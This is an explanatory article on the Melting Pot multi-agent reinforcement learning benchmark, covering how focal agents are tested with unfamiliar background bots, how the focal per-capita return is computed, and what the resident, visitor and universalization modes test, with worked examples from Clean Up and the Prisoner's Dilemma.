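# Focal and background populations in Melting Pot: how the benchmark tests learning agents with unfamiliar co-players

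## What is Melting Pot, and why does it test agents with strangers?

Melting Pot is a suite of multi-agent computer games for testing artificial agents that learn by trial and error. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) released it in 2021 and expanded it in 2022. The agents being tested first train in a game with one another, for as long as their developers like. In the test, the game world stays the same, but bots that the agents have never met take some of the players' places. The agents being tested are called the focal population, and the bots are called the background population. The main score is the focal population's average reward in the test. The suite's name refers to this mixing of populations, which *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) compares to people from different cultures immigrating to the same place.

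### Learning among other learners

The agents learn by reinforcement learning. At each time step, an agent receives an observation (in Melting Pot, a small picture of its surroundings), chooses an action, and sometimes gets a reward, which is a number, such as one point for eating an apple. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed and done so far. A neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network to favor actions that led to more reward. An *episode* is one run of a game from start to finish, and an agent's *return* is the total reward it collects in an episode.

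When an agent is alone in a game, the rules of the world it learns about are fixed. They may involve chance, but they don't change as the agent improves. When several agents learn together, the other agents' policies are in effect part of each agent's environment, and those policies keep changing. For example, whether an agent should walk through a narrow doorway depends on what the agent on the other side tends to do, and that can change as the other agent learns. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes the result in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL): two situations can look identical to an agent but turn out differently because its co-players have changed their strategies in the meantime. Each update to one agent's policy can also change the *best response* to it, meaning the policy that gets the most reward against it.

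Training often settles down anyway, and by then the agents have learned how to earn reward with these particular co-players. Two agents that keep meeting in the doorway may form a habit in which the one coming from the left goes first. The opposite habit would work just as well, but an agent with the first habit and an agent with the second will either collide or both wait. Nothing in the training reward prepares them for that. Agents that have adapted to their training partners in this way have *overfitted* to their co-players.

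### How much agents lose with a new partner

The loss can be large even when the new partner was trained in the same way as the old one, with only a different random seed. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained several pairs of policies this way, then swapped partners between pairs. In laser tag, where a player scores a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam, pairs that had trained together scored a combined 30.44 points per episode, while pairs from different runs scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On two larger maps, where players see a smaller share of what is going on, the loss was 62.5% and 71.7%. In a game of gathering apples it was 0.3%, presumably because that game requires no coordination.

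Self-play, the method of training an agent with copies or past versions of itself, has produced programs that beat human experts at Go without having met a human in training. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue that how well self-play prepares an agent for unfamiliar players depends on the kind of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent can plan for the worst its opponent could do, so an unexpected mistake by the opponent only helps. In their small example, the agent counts on 3 points and gets 7. In a game with a shared payoff, the agent relies on its partner to do its part. In the example, it heads for a joint reward of 8, but the partner goes the other way and both end up with 1.

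To test the idea, Carroll and colleagues built a kitchen game based on the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver the soup. Agents trained through self-play did very well when paired with themselves, but drastically worse when paired with a model of human play that the researchers had trained on recorded games. The pattern was the same with real people, though weaker.

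Clashing habits are only part of the problem. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately in each of the same kitchens. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, an agent scored 163 on average with the partner from its own training and 59 with partners from other runs. In Cramped Room the scores were 259 and 257, so the choice of partner hardly mattered there. The researchers then repeated the training but started episodes from situations that had come up when agents from different runs played together. Each agent still trained only with itself, so agents from different runs had no way to settle on shared habits. The gap still fell from 104 points to 44 in Counter Circuit, and from 61 to 8 in another kitchen, Forced Coordination.

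Much of the failure came from strangers leading the agents into situations they had never seen, where the agents stopped doing anything useful. (Gessler and colleagues describe the gap as nearly closed in all kitchens, which seems too strong because 71 points remained in Coordination Ring.) A low score with unfamiliar co-players can therefore have at least two causes, unfamiliar situations and clashing habits, and the score alone doesn't separate them. Clashing habits also remain a problem. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) describes independent training runs as often ending in incompatible conventions.

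### Why training scores hide the fault, and what a test set does about it

Developers who test agents only with their training partners won't see any of this. Agents' *self-play score*, the return they get with those partners, rises when they get better at the game, but also when they just adapt to each other. On the hardest laser-tag map, the pairs scored a respectable-looking 20.15 points, but the same policies scored only 5.71 with unfamiliar partners after the swap. Agapiou and colleagues warn that without a measure of generalization, researchers may see progress where agents are only becoming "increasingly overfit to one another's behavior".

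The same problem arose long ago in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. The standard solution is to keep part of the data out of training and test the program on that part. A program that has memorized its training pictures, for example, will do badly on the test pictures. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, became the best-known benchmark of this kind.

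Reinforcement learning researchers were slow to adopt this practice. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) criticized the custom of training and testing agents in the same environments. They built CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels, and tested agents on levels not used in training. Agents overfitted substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and some overfitting was still noticeable at 16,000. The test levels were unfamiliar, but each agent played alone.

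### New co-players instead of new games

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, wanted a test set for agents that live among other agents. They saw the work involved as the obstacle, because adding a test environment for reinforcement learning takes roughly as much work as designing and programming a new computer game, whereas labelling another photograph takes little. Automatic level generation, as in CoinRun, partly reduces this work, but it produces more levels of the same game.

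Their way out starts from the fact that causes the overfitting in the first place. One agent's behaviour is part of another agent's environment, so anyone who replaces the co-players has made a new environment, without touching the map or the rules. People don't have to program the new co-players' every move by hand either, because reinforcement learning can train them. Leibo and colleagues condense the idea into what they call an "equation":

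**substrate + background population = scenario**

The *substrate* is the game world without its players. It consists of the map, objects, rules and rewards. A *scenario* is a substrate with bots filling some of the player slots, and it is used only for testing. The focal agents may train in the substrate without limit, but they never train in a scenario or encounter its bots before the test. The test is *zero-shot*, meaning the agents get no further training on the new situation.

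The first release gives some support to the argument, because it had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, or about four tests for each game that somebody had to build. This saves some work, but somebody still has to decide how the bots in each scenario should behave, train them to do it, and check that they do.

Melting Pot tests only how agents handle changes in the behaviour of other individuals. The announcement that came with the release, *Melting Pot* by Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), distinguishes these from changes in the physical environment, such as weather or lighting, and argues that changes in behaviour matter at least as much and have been studied much less. An agent with an excellent score might still fail on a slightly altered map, because the suite does not test for this.

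### One river, several kinds of company

Clean Up, one of the substrates in both versions of the suite, illustrates the equation. Seven players share a map with an orchard and a river. A player earns one point for each apple it eats, and the others earn nothing. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate. The dirtier the river, the more slowly the apples grow, and beyond a certain level of pollution they stop growing. Players can clean only the water directly in front of them, so they have to leave the orchard to do it, and cleaning earns no points. Players can also fire a beam that removes another player from the game for 50 steps.

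The group does best if some players keep the river clean throughout, but each player does better by staying among the apples while others clean. The clean river is what economists call a public good, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they contributed. Players who benefit without contributing are called free riders.

The right behaviour depends heavily on the co-players, even when the map and rules stay the same. In one scenario that Agapiou and colleagues describe, three focal players join four bots that spend much of their time cleaning the river and don't react if the focal players never help. The focal players should eat rather than clean, since the bots rarely eat and already keep the river clean. An agent that always cleans wastes its time here. In another scenario, four focal players join three bots that never clean. The focal players have to do all the cleaning, preferably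 at the same time, or too few apples will grow and the bots will eat them first. A third scenario has six focal players and one bot that cleans whenever at least two others are cleaning.

### The self-driving fleet and its three demands

Leibo and colleagues use the example of a company that makes self-driving cars to explain what they want from a trained population. Each car will make its own decisions on the road. The company doesn't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' cars or the majority. Their share may also change from one day to the next, for example if a competitor recalls its cars or a government bans human driving. The cars' interests also conflict, because each car serves its own passenger best by going as fast as possible, but if they all push ahead, the congestion slows everyone down.

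From this example Leibo and colleagues draw three demands on the agents, whether one takes them singly or in groups:

1. They should do well across a range of social situations in which individuals depend on one another.
2. They should deal effectively with unfamiliar individuals they did not see in training, who may well be human.
3. They should pass a *universalization* test, which is to say that there should be a good answer to the question "what if everyone behaved like that?"

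Melting Pot accounts for the uncertainty about the fleet's share of the traffic with two kinds of scenario. Focal players are in the majority in resident mode, and bots are in the majority in visitor mode. A separate test covers the third demand by using no bots and filling every place with copies of a single policy.

The example matches the suite less closely on the second demand. The bots were trained by reinforcement learning, so a good score is evidence of how an agent performs with artificial strangers, and how far that carries over to human strangers is a separate question. The project's current page, Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot*, lists the first two demands but not universalization.

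### The suite from 2021 to the present

The 2021 release covered purely competitive games, games in which all players want the same thing, and a range of mixed cases. Most substrates had around eight players, though the number ranged from two to sixteen. Melting Pot 2.0, released in 2022, had over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. It added support for games in which players have different roles, with different observations and actions. Agapiou and colleagues also broadened the project's purpose beyond that of the first paper. They hoped researchers working on basic AI capabilities would use simulated societies to think about social consequences before anyone deploys a system.

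For version 2.0, the developers replaced all the original substrates, bots and scenarios with new ones, according to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, a record of the software's versions. A Clean Up score from 2021 and one from 2.0 therefore come from different tests, despite the shared name.

A 2023 contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, was based on the suite, and in June 2024 the developers added the contest's scenarios to the public version. Two of them contained mistakes. One Clean Up scenario used the wrong bot, and one scenario in another game, Territory, exactly duplicated the one next to it. Version 2.4.0, the latest release listed as of mid-2026, corrected both.

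Development has otherwise slowed to maintenance. The project page still lists over 50 substrates and now lists over 256 scenarios. Automated tools submitted 46 of the 48 proposed code changes in a one-year count from 2025 in ecosyste.ms' *dm-meltingpot*.

Researchers still use the suite, though not always as its designers intended. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) stays close to the original idea and reports tests in a two-player version of the mining game Coop Mining, with three of the official bots as partners, none of which were used in training. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses three substrates from version 2.4.0, including Clean Up, but mainly measures how well an agent's behaviour matches an assigned persona, rather than the return agents earn among unfamiliar bots.

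## How is a test scenario put together and scored?

### The game

Formally, a substrate is an *N*-player partially observable general-sum Markov game. *N* is the number of player slots, which is seven in Clean Up. In a *Markov* game, the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the players' actions. *Partially observable* means each player sees only part of the state. *General-sum* means the players' rewards don't have to add up to a fixed total.

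Each time step goes as follows:

1. The game is in a state *s*. In Clean Up, this includes where every player stands, where the apples are and how dirty the river is.
2. An observation function gives each player its own view of *s*. In most substrates the view is a picture of 88 by 88 pixels that covers 11 by 11 squares, with nine rows ahead of the player and one behind.
3. All players choose their actions at once.
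4. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, based on *s* and all *N* actions. A reward function gives each player its own reward.

Agents have to learn the rules by playing. An agent new to Clean Up, for example, has to find out that a dirty river stops the apples from growing.

A policy, written π, gives a probability for each action the player could take next. The agents in DeepMind's experiments use an LSTM, a neural network with an internal memory that it updates at every step, to keep track of what they have seen and done. Player *i*'s return, written $R_i$, is its expected total reward in an episode when a particular set of policies fills the *N* places.

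### Drawing the players and averaging their returns

Leibo and colleagues use "population" to mean a probability distribution over policies. If a training method produces seven agents for Clean Up, the focal population *f* might give each of them a probability of 1/7. The background population *g* is a distribution over bots. Before an episode starts, the evaluator fills each place by drawing a policy from *f* or from *g*.

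A list of zeros and ones, **c** = (c₁, …, c_N), settles which places belong to whom. A one marks a focal place and a zero marks a bot's place. In the Clean Up scenario where four focal players meet three bots that never clean, **c** could be (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The number of ones is *m* and the number of zeros is *n*, so here *m* = 4 and *n* = 3. The main score is the *focal per-capita return*:

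$$\text{focal per-capita return} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{c_1 R_1 + c_2 R_2 + \cdots + c_N R_N}{m}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the possible draws of policies. The evaluator draws a policy separately for each place *i*, from *f* if $c_i = 1$ and from *g* if $c_i = 0$. Since $c_i$ is zero for the bots, the sum includes only the focal players' returns, and dividing it by *m* gives the focal players' mean return.

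Suppose the four focal players in one Clean Up episode eat 10, 14, 8 and 12 apples, and the three bots eat 40 each. The focal players' mean for that episode is 44/4 = 11. The bots' 120 apples aren't counted, although they are a large part of why the focal players got so few.

Since the formula averages over all possible draws and chance events, researchers can only estimate its value by playing many episodes. The 2023 competition used 4 episodes per submission in the first phase, 20 in the second and 80 for the final ranking (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Melting Pot Contest*).

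The software follows the definitions closely. In the instructions that Google DeepMind gives for adding a scenario, an entry names the substrate, the number of focal players, the number of bots and the set from which the program draws the bots. (The example has four focal players and three bots.)

### The smaller game that the focal players face

The bots don't learn during a test. Because their policies are fixed, they can be treated as part of the game's environment, like the pollution that builds up in the river. If a bot would step towards the river with probability 0.7 and stay put with probability 0.3, the game moves it towards the river with probability 0.7. Leibo and colleagues average over the bots' choices in this way, which turns the *N*-player game into an *m*-player game with the bots' behaviour built into its transitions and rewards.

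Users of the software see this smaller game. In *Melting Pot Testing*, a question on the project's public code page, LukasSchaefer (2021) asked how to run the tests. Leibo explained that a scenario with three focal agents and five bots reports three players, even though eight take part.

Because the bots have memories, the smaller game produced by the averaging is a Markov game only if its state includes those memories as well as the state of the map. In another Clean Up scenario, for example, the bots clean for 200 steps, then eat for 200 steps, and repeat. What happens next depends on whether a bot has just started cleaning or is about to leave the river, and the map doesn't show this.

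*Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) works this out for cooperative games. It freezes the policies of all agents but one and defines the problem the remaining agent faces. The hidden state of that problem combines the state of the environment with the internal states of the frozen agents. If those internal states were complete histories of observations, their number would grow exponentially with time, so the paper uses agents with a limited number of internal states. An LSTM also compresses the past, but into a list of numbers instead of one of a small set of states.

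The focal players also don't know which bots they have drawn. In a scenario of Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which players plant and eat colored berries, fourteen focal players join two bots that the designers picked for their tendency to plant either red or green. The focal players can find out which only by watching. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) proves that when opponents come from a mixture of strategies, finding the best response amounts to solving a problem whose state includes the strategies actually drawn, which the player can't observe. The paper describes the general problem as intractable. This is one reason why nobody can calculate the best possible score for a scenario, and why DeepMind estimates it by training agents on the scenario.

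An agent that remembers enough can still do well. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) points out that not knowing an opponent's policy is no formal obstacle if the state contains the whole relevant history, since that history holds all the evidence the player has about whom it is facing. Melting Pot tests are zero-shot, which rules out further training, but an agent can still watch a bot for 100 steps and then change its behaviour, because the contents of its memory can change while its network stays fixed.

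The agent also doesn't have to reconstruct everything about the bots. In *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019) give the example of a waiter who may only need to know how long a dish will take, not how the cook prepares it. They prove that a smaller model of the other agents' influence can be enough to compute an exact best response in games where every agent can have its own rewards. In Clean Up, a focal player might do well if it can predict how dirty the river will be, whichever bots are responsible.

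Because the bots are fixed, the rules of this smaller game stay the same from one episode to the next, unlike in training. If there is only one focal player, the test is a hard but ordinary single-agent problem.

### Why a fixed division of labour does badly

The formula draws each focal player independently, so the same agent can fill two or more places in an episode. In contrast, Leibo and colleagues trained one agent for each place, and every agent took part in every training episode.

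This matters if the agents have specialized. Suppose that seven agents have trained together in Clean Up, and that two of them always clean while the other five only eat. Every training episode then has exactly two cleaners, the river stays clean, and the training score looks fine. Now put this population in the scenario with four focal players and three bots that never clean. Each draw has a 5/7 chance of picking an eater. The probability that all four draws do so is

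$$\left(\frac{5}{7}\right)^4 = \frac{625}{2401} \approx 26\%$$

In about one episode in four, nobody in the game cleans. The river fills with pollution and the apples stop growing.

Only four of the seven places are left for focal players, so a cleaner could be missing even if every draw had to pick a different agent. Independent draws make this more likely because they can pick the same agent more than once.

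| Cleaners among the four focal players | Independent draws | Four different agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 14% |
| One | 42% | 57% |
| Two | 25% | 29% |
| Three or four | 7% | 0% |

The average number of cleaners is the same in both columns, 8/7 or about 1.14, but the number varies more from episode to episode with independent draws. The extra cleaners in some episodes don't make up for the lack of cleaners in others, because apple growth drops to zero once pollution passes a threshold.

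Leibo and colleagues intended this penalty because they want agents to be generalists that take on roles in response to what the others are doing. A training method can determine which policies are in the population, but not which of them will meet, so training one agent for the river and another for the orchard doesn't guarantee that both will be present. If the agents do specialize, the population needs extra specialists. With five cleaners and two eaters, the probability of drawing no cleaner in four draws falls to (2/7)⁴, or less than 1%, although such a population may have too few eaters. For social dilemmas like Clean Up, Trivedi and colleagues recommend that every agent divide its time between the public good and collecting rewards.

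Universalization makes the penalty harsher, because a single draw from *f* fills all *N* places. For the population with two cleaners and five eaters, there is a 5/7 (71%) chance that the whole group consists of eaters. Leibo and colleagues found signs of this in Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, a game in which players carry molecules and have to keep two cycles of reactions running. Agents trained with OPRE, a learning algorithm designed for multiplayer games, did well in training and in the other scenarios but had low universalization scores. Leibo and colleagues conclude that some of the agents had learned specialized policies that relied on others behaving in a particular way. Because universalization needs no bots, developers could make it part of training, so Leibo and colleagues use it to diagnose failures rather than to test generalization to strangers.

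Developers can avoid the problem of missing specialists by training one network to fill every place, as one of Google DeepMind's training examples for the suite does. The population then contains a single policy, so the focal players are always copies of one another. They can still divide the work, but only according to what each one observes. For example, the player nearest the river could clean.

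Whether the penalty is reasonable depends on how people will use the agents. It is reasonable for the self-driving fleet, because the company can't choose which of its cars arrive at a junction together. A company that sells a fixed team of complementary robots could reasonably object that nobody will combine the robots at random.

Research on *ad hoc teamwork*, in which agents cooperate with teammates they haven't trained with, uses a similar split but doesn't always draw players in the same way. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) divides a team into controlled agents, whose policies the designer produces, and uncontrolled agents, who make up the rest. As in Melting Pot, the designer can't decide how many of each there will be. But the agents all work on a shared task, while players in Melting Pot may have conflicting interests.

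The experiments in *Shapley Machine* (2025) first draw the number of uncontrolled agents, then pick one of five groups of pretrained agents to supply them, sampling without replacement, so all uncontrolled teammates in an episode come from the same group. Melting Pot's formula draws background bots one at a time, as it does focal players, so any combination of bots in the background population can occur.

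### Roles in Melting Pot 2.0

The 2021 version fully supported only games in which all players had the same possible observations and actions. For version 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues introduced *roles*. Each player *i* has a role $r_i$, which determines what it can observe and do. Players with different roles can also have different interests. For example, in Allelopathic Harvest, a player gets two points for eating a berry of its preferred color and one point for any other. By default, eight of the sixteen players prefer red berries and eight prefer green.

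A *substrate factory* is a function that takes a list of roles and returns a game with one place for each role. Each factory has a minimum and maximum number of players. A scenario can therefore differ from the default training game in its mix of roles as well as its co-players. In one scenario of Allelopathic Harvest, all four focal players prefer red berries, and the other twelve places go to bots that tend to plant green. The focal players are used to games where half the players prefer red, but here they have to go along with the majority.

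Both populations now have a separate distribution of policies for each role, $f(\pi \mid r)$ for the focal population and $g(\pi \mid r)$ for the background population. To fill a place with role $r_i$, the evaluator draws a policy from $f(\pi \mid r_i)$ if the place is focal and from $g(\pi \mid r_i)$ if it belongs to a bot. The score is still the mean return of the focal players.

Roles reduce the penalty on specialization. An agent that only plays as a player that prefers red berries can adapt completely to that role, because the evaluator will never draw it for a place whose role prefers green ones. Specialization is still penalized among agents that share a role. In their experiments, Agapiou and colleagues shuffled the default roles among the places in each training episode and let each agent play at most once per episode, always in the same role. But in the tests they drew agents with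 replacement, so one agent could play in several places at once.

### What developers may use in training

Agapiou and colleagues say "anything goes" in training, except training on the test set. They didn't want training rules to limit researchers' creativity, and they argue that a strict common test makes such rules unnecessary.

Developers may even give an agent information in training that it won't have in a test, such as what its co-players observe and how much reward they get. This information is often used to train a *critic*, a part of the network that estimates future reward. The critic helps to improve the policy but isn't needed for choosing actions. In the version 2.0 experiments, OPRE's critic had access to the co-players' observations. If the policy itself comes to depend on such information, it will do badly in the scenarios, where the information is missing.

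Developers may not use the bots. In version 2.0, they know the substrate factory when they train, but the protocol treats a scenario's list of roles, number of focal players and background population as unknown.

In ordinary use, the separation between training and test depends on researchers' honesty. The bots' trained networks are in the same public repository as the games, and anyone can install the suite with one command. A researcher could train agents against the bots and report the result as a zero-shot score, and no one could tell from the score alone.

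Even honest researchers can let the test influence their agents. If they train twenty versions of an agent, try them all on the scenarios and publish the best one, they have used the test set to choose it, even though no version learned from the bots. Agapiou and colleagues tuned their learning algorithms' settings partly on the returns of agents trained directly in test scenarios, on a limited set of substrates, so the scenarios had some indirect influence on the settings. They didn't use generalization scores for this tuning.

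The 2023 contest had a stronger safeguard because the organizers ranked entrants on 51 hidden scenarios. Under the rules published by AIcrowd (2023), the contest's host platform, entrants could not access these scenarios. They could use 22 other, public scenarios however they wished, including to study the bots. However, for ten days teams received scores on 12 of the hidden scenarios and could adjust their agents in response, though they never saw the bots' code. The contest's scenarios are now public, so this protection no longer applies.

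### Why the bots' rewards don't count

Agapiou and colleagues wanted one main measure that works across all the games, so they rejected scoring a scenario by the total reward of everyone in it, though that might seem more natural in a suite so concerned with cooperation. The total is useless as a measure in zero-sum games. In Arena Running with Scissors in the Matrix, an eight-player version of rock-paper-scissors, whatever one player wins in an encounter the other loses, so the total is always zero, whether the focal players win every encounter or act at random.

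The focal mean does separate these cases. If all the rewards add up to zero, the focal players' total is the bots' total with the sign reversed, which gives

$$\text{focal mean} = -\frac{n}{m} \times \text{bots' mean}$$

With five focal players and three bots, for example, a loss of 0.5 points per bot means a gain of 0.3 points per focal player. Points that focal players win from each other cancel out, so only what they win from the bots affects the score. (It also follows that a zero-sum game without bots always has a score of zero, which is why Leibo and colleagues didn't train agents on the group's average reward in these games.)

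In other games the total has some use, but it mixes the focal players' results with the bots'. If four focal players do all the cleaning in Clean Up and three free-riding bots eat nearly all the apples, the total can be high while the focal players get almost nothing. The focal mean shows this exploitation. But it rises by the same amount whether focal players take ten apples from the bots or eat ten that grew only because the focal players cleaned, so researchers who care about the difference also need to look at the bots' returns.

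The contest shows that the choice isn't obvious even to people who know the suite well. Trivedi and colleagues chose scenarios in which an agent could achieve its goals while promoting social welfare, which they defined as the sum of all players' returns, including those of the bots. But they ranked the entries by focal return alone.

The score is a mean over the focal players, so with only one focal player it is that player's own return, and cleaning the river raises the score only if that player eats some of the extra apples. When six focal players share the river with one bot, an apple adds the same amount to the score whichever of the six eats it. A player that cleans for the whole episode and eats nothing can then raise the score, even though an agent trained on its own reward has no direct incentive to do this.

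## What do the resident and visitor modes each test?

A scenario's *mode* depends on the number of focal players, *m*, and the number of bots, *n*. The suite has three modes with bots, plus the universalization test, which has none.

| Test | Who fills the places | What it usually tests |
|---|---|---|
| Resident mode | *m* > *n* | Whether a group's cooperation survives a few strangers |
| Visitor mode | *m* < *n* | Whether newcomers can work out how the majority behaves and adapt |
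| Half-and-half mode | *m* = *n* | How a group copes with an equal number of strangers |
| Universalization | Copies of one focal policy, no bots | What happens if everyone behaves alike |

A population needs to do well in both resident and visitor modes because its developers don't know how many of its members will be in a test. Trivedi and colleagues point out that policies that work for a few individuals often fail when many use them. One player who takes too much of a shared resource may do little harm in a large group, but many such players can destroy the resource.

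The mode describes only whether the focal players or the bots are in the majority. How the focal players should act also depends on the game and on how the bots behave. Nobody tells an agent which mode it is in.

### Joining an established majority

Leibo and colleagues often use visitor mode to test whether an agent can observe the majority's conventions and follow them without retraining. For example, in the Allelopathic Harvest scenario with twelve bots that plant green berries, the four focal players get twice as much reward from a red berry as from a green one, but they should still help turn the map green.

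The reason is that an unripe berry is more likely to ripen when more berries share its color. The map has 348 berry plants, at first divided equally among red, green and blue, and players can change the color of unripe berries. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶ × *b*, where *b* is the number of berries of its color on the map. If all the plants are unripe, about one berry ripens every five steps when the colors are equally common, and about three berries ripen every five steps when every plant has the same color.

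Suppose a share *x* of the plants is red and the rest are green, and that a focal player eats a fixed share of whatever ripens. Its reward is then proportional to

$$2x^2 + (1-x)^2$$

An all-green map gives 1 and an all-red map gives 2, but an even split gives only 0.75. The value returns to 1 only when two thirds of the plants are red. Four players are unlikely to reach that share against twelve who plant green, and if they fall short, they do worse than if they had planted green too.

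Adapting to the majority sometimes means acting differently from it. In Clean Up, three focal players who join four river-cleaning bots should eat the apples instead of helping to clean. In one scenario of the Prisoner's Dilemma, discussed below, a visitor earns the most by exploiting the majority. An agent that only imitated its co-players would pass the test in Allelopathic Harvest but fail these two.

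### Holding a group together

Resident mode usually tests whether the cooperation a population developed in training is robust to a few unfamiliar players. The Clean Up scenario with four focal players and three free-riding bots is a hard test because nearly half the players contribute nothing. Even a population with enough cleaners can fail if its cleaners stop when others don't help.

In the two Clean Up scenarios, focal players collected far more apples with the altruistic bots than with the free riders. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE, each in a selfish version, trained on each agent's own reward, and a *prosocial* version, trained on the group's average reward. With the free riders, the best of the six populations collected 28.4 apples per focal player, and all three selfish ones collected none. With the altruistic bots, the worst of the six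 collected 91.5. The altruistic bots did the cleaning for the focal players, so the higher returns don't mean that the agents were better visitors than residents. A raw return is only meaningful when compared with other returns in the same scenario.

In Bach or Stravinsky in the Matrix, two players with different tastes earn points only if they choose the same composer. The one whose favorite they choose gets 3 points and the other gets 2. In the resident scenario, seven focal players meet one bot that always makes the same choice, and Agapiou and colleagues want the seven to keep to their own convention, if they have one. In the visitor scenario, a single focal player meets seven bots that choose Stravinsky. If it prefers Bach, it should still give in, because it gets 2 points by agreeing and nothing by insisting. An agent that never gives in could do well in the resident scenario and badly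 in the visitor scenario.

A weakness of resident mode is that the focal players mostly interact with each other. With seven focal players and one bot, six of a focal player's seven possible partners come from its own population. The agents may therefore do well without responding to the bot.

Two scenarios of Territory: Rooms help to detect whether a population scores well with an unfamiliar player only because it doesn't respond to that player. Nine players start in separate rooms, earn reward by claiming walls, and can remove one another from the game. In the resident scenario, eight focal players share the map with a bot that does nothing, and the unclaimed territory could tempt them into a destructive fight. In the visitor scenario, one focal player joins eight of these bots and could claim far more than its usual share. If a population does well in the resident scenario but not in the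 visitor scenario, Agapiou and colleagues conclude that it probably just failed to respond to the idle bot. Its good resident score is then weak evidence that its cooperation can withstand a disturbance.

### The same bots in different proportions

In Capture the Flag, half-and-half mode puts four focal players on one team and four bots on the other, so each focal player has familiar teammates and unfamiliar opponents. Half-and-half mode also covers two-player games with one focal player and one bot, where neither is in the majority and the distinction between residents and visitors doesn't apply.

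Commons Harvest: Partnership uses the same type of bot in all three modes, so the effect of changing the proportions of focal and background players is easier to see. Sixteen players collect apples, which grow back only if other apples remain nearby. The best patches are in rooms with two entrances, so defending a room takes two players. The bots are good partners that guard an entrance and collect apples from only one side of the room.

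The table gives the mean return per focal player that Leibo and colleagues measured for two of the algorithms. The first row comes from training.

| Focal players and bots | Selfish A3C | Prosocial A3C | Selfish V-MPO | Prosocial V-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 0 | 19.5 | 20.1 | 21.1 | 45.3 |
| 12 and 4 | 19.0 | 8.3 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| 8 and 8 | 17.7 | 1.6 | 28.3 | 12.5 |
| 4 and 12 | 17.3 | 0.9 | 35.1 | 4.6 |

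The prosocial V-MPO agents did best in training by a wide margin, but their return fell further as bots replaced more of their familiar partners, while the selfish V-MPO agents' return rose. This suggests the prosocial agents had learned to cooperate with each other rather than with good partners in general.

Their low return as visitors wasn't inevitable, because an agent trained directly on that scenario earned 44.0. But the bots also compete for the rooms, so some of the loss may come from focal players who never got into one. The figures come from a single training run per algorithm, so small differences between them mean little.

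### A worked example: the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A common version of the game has these payoffs:

- If both cooperate, each gets 3 points.
- If both defect, each gets 1 point.
- If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators. In Melting Pot's eight-player version, Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, players collect green items that stand for cooperation and red items that stand for defection. When two players meet, the mix of items each carries determines its strategy and both players' rewards.

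The 2021 suite has one scenario with a single focal visitor and seven bots that cooperate, and another with six focal residents and two such bots. To see how the mode changes the best policy, suppose that every pair of players meets exactly once and that each meeting has the payoffs above. (The 2021 game paid a lone defector 4 points, not 5, but this doesn't change the order of the policies in either scenario.)

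The visitor has seven meetings, all with bots. It gets 5 points per meeting if it defects and 3 if it cooperates.

Each resident also has seven meetings, five with other residents and two with bots. If the residents defect on everyone, each gets 1 point from every other resident and 5 from every bot, which makes 5 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 15 points. If they cooperate with everyone, each gets 7 × 3 = 21. If they cooperate with each other and defect on the bots, each gets 5 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 25. Dividing by seven gives the points per meeting:

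| Policy of the focal players | One visitor, seven bots | Six residents, two bots |
|---|---|---|
| Defect on everyone | 5 | 15/7 ≈ 2.14 |
| Cooperate with everyone | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate with focal players, defect on bots | 5 | 25/7 ≈ 3.57 |

Always defecting scores higher than always cooperating for the visitor, but lower for the residents. With *n* cooperating bots among the eight players, each focal player scores 7 + 4*n* points over seven meetings if they all defect every time, and 21 if they all cooperate every time. Defecting therefore scores higher when there are at least four bots, so developers who commit to either policy are guessing how many bots the test will include.

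The policy in the last row is at least as good as the others in both scenarios, but it requires players to recognize members of their own population. This is difficult because cooperating residents and cooperating bots both collect green items. Each player keeps one color throughout an episode, but the game reshuffles the colors between episodes, so agents can't learn in training which colors belong to their own population.

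One team in the 2023 contest considered this policy ideal but found it too hard to tell focal players from bots from the images alone. According to Trivedi and colleagues, the team trained its agents only to cooperate, because pure cooperation generally gave a higher mean focal return across scenarios than pure defection. Some other teams programmed their agents to recognize one another.

The reversal also appears in trained agents. In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, selfish A3C agents earned more than prosocial ones as visitors (30.9 versus 5.7) but less as residents (10.7 versus 13.7). Returns for OPRE and V-MPO differed in the same directions.

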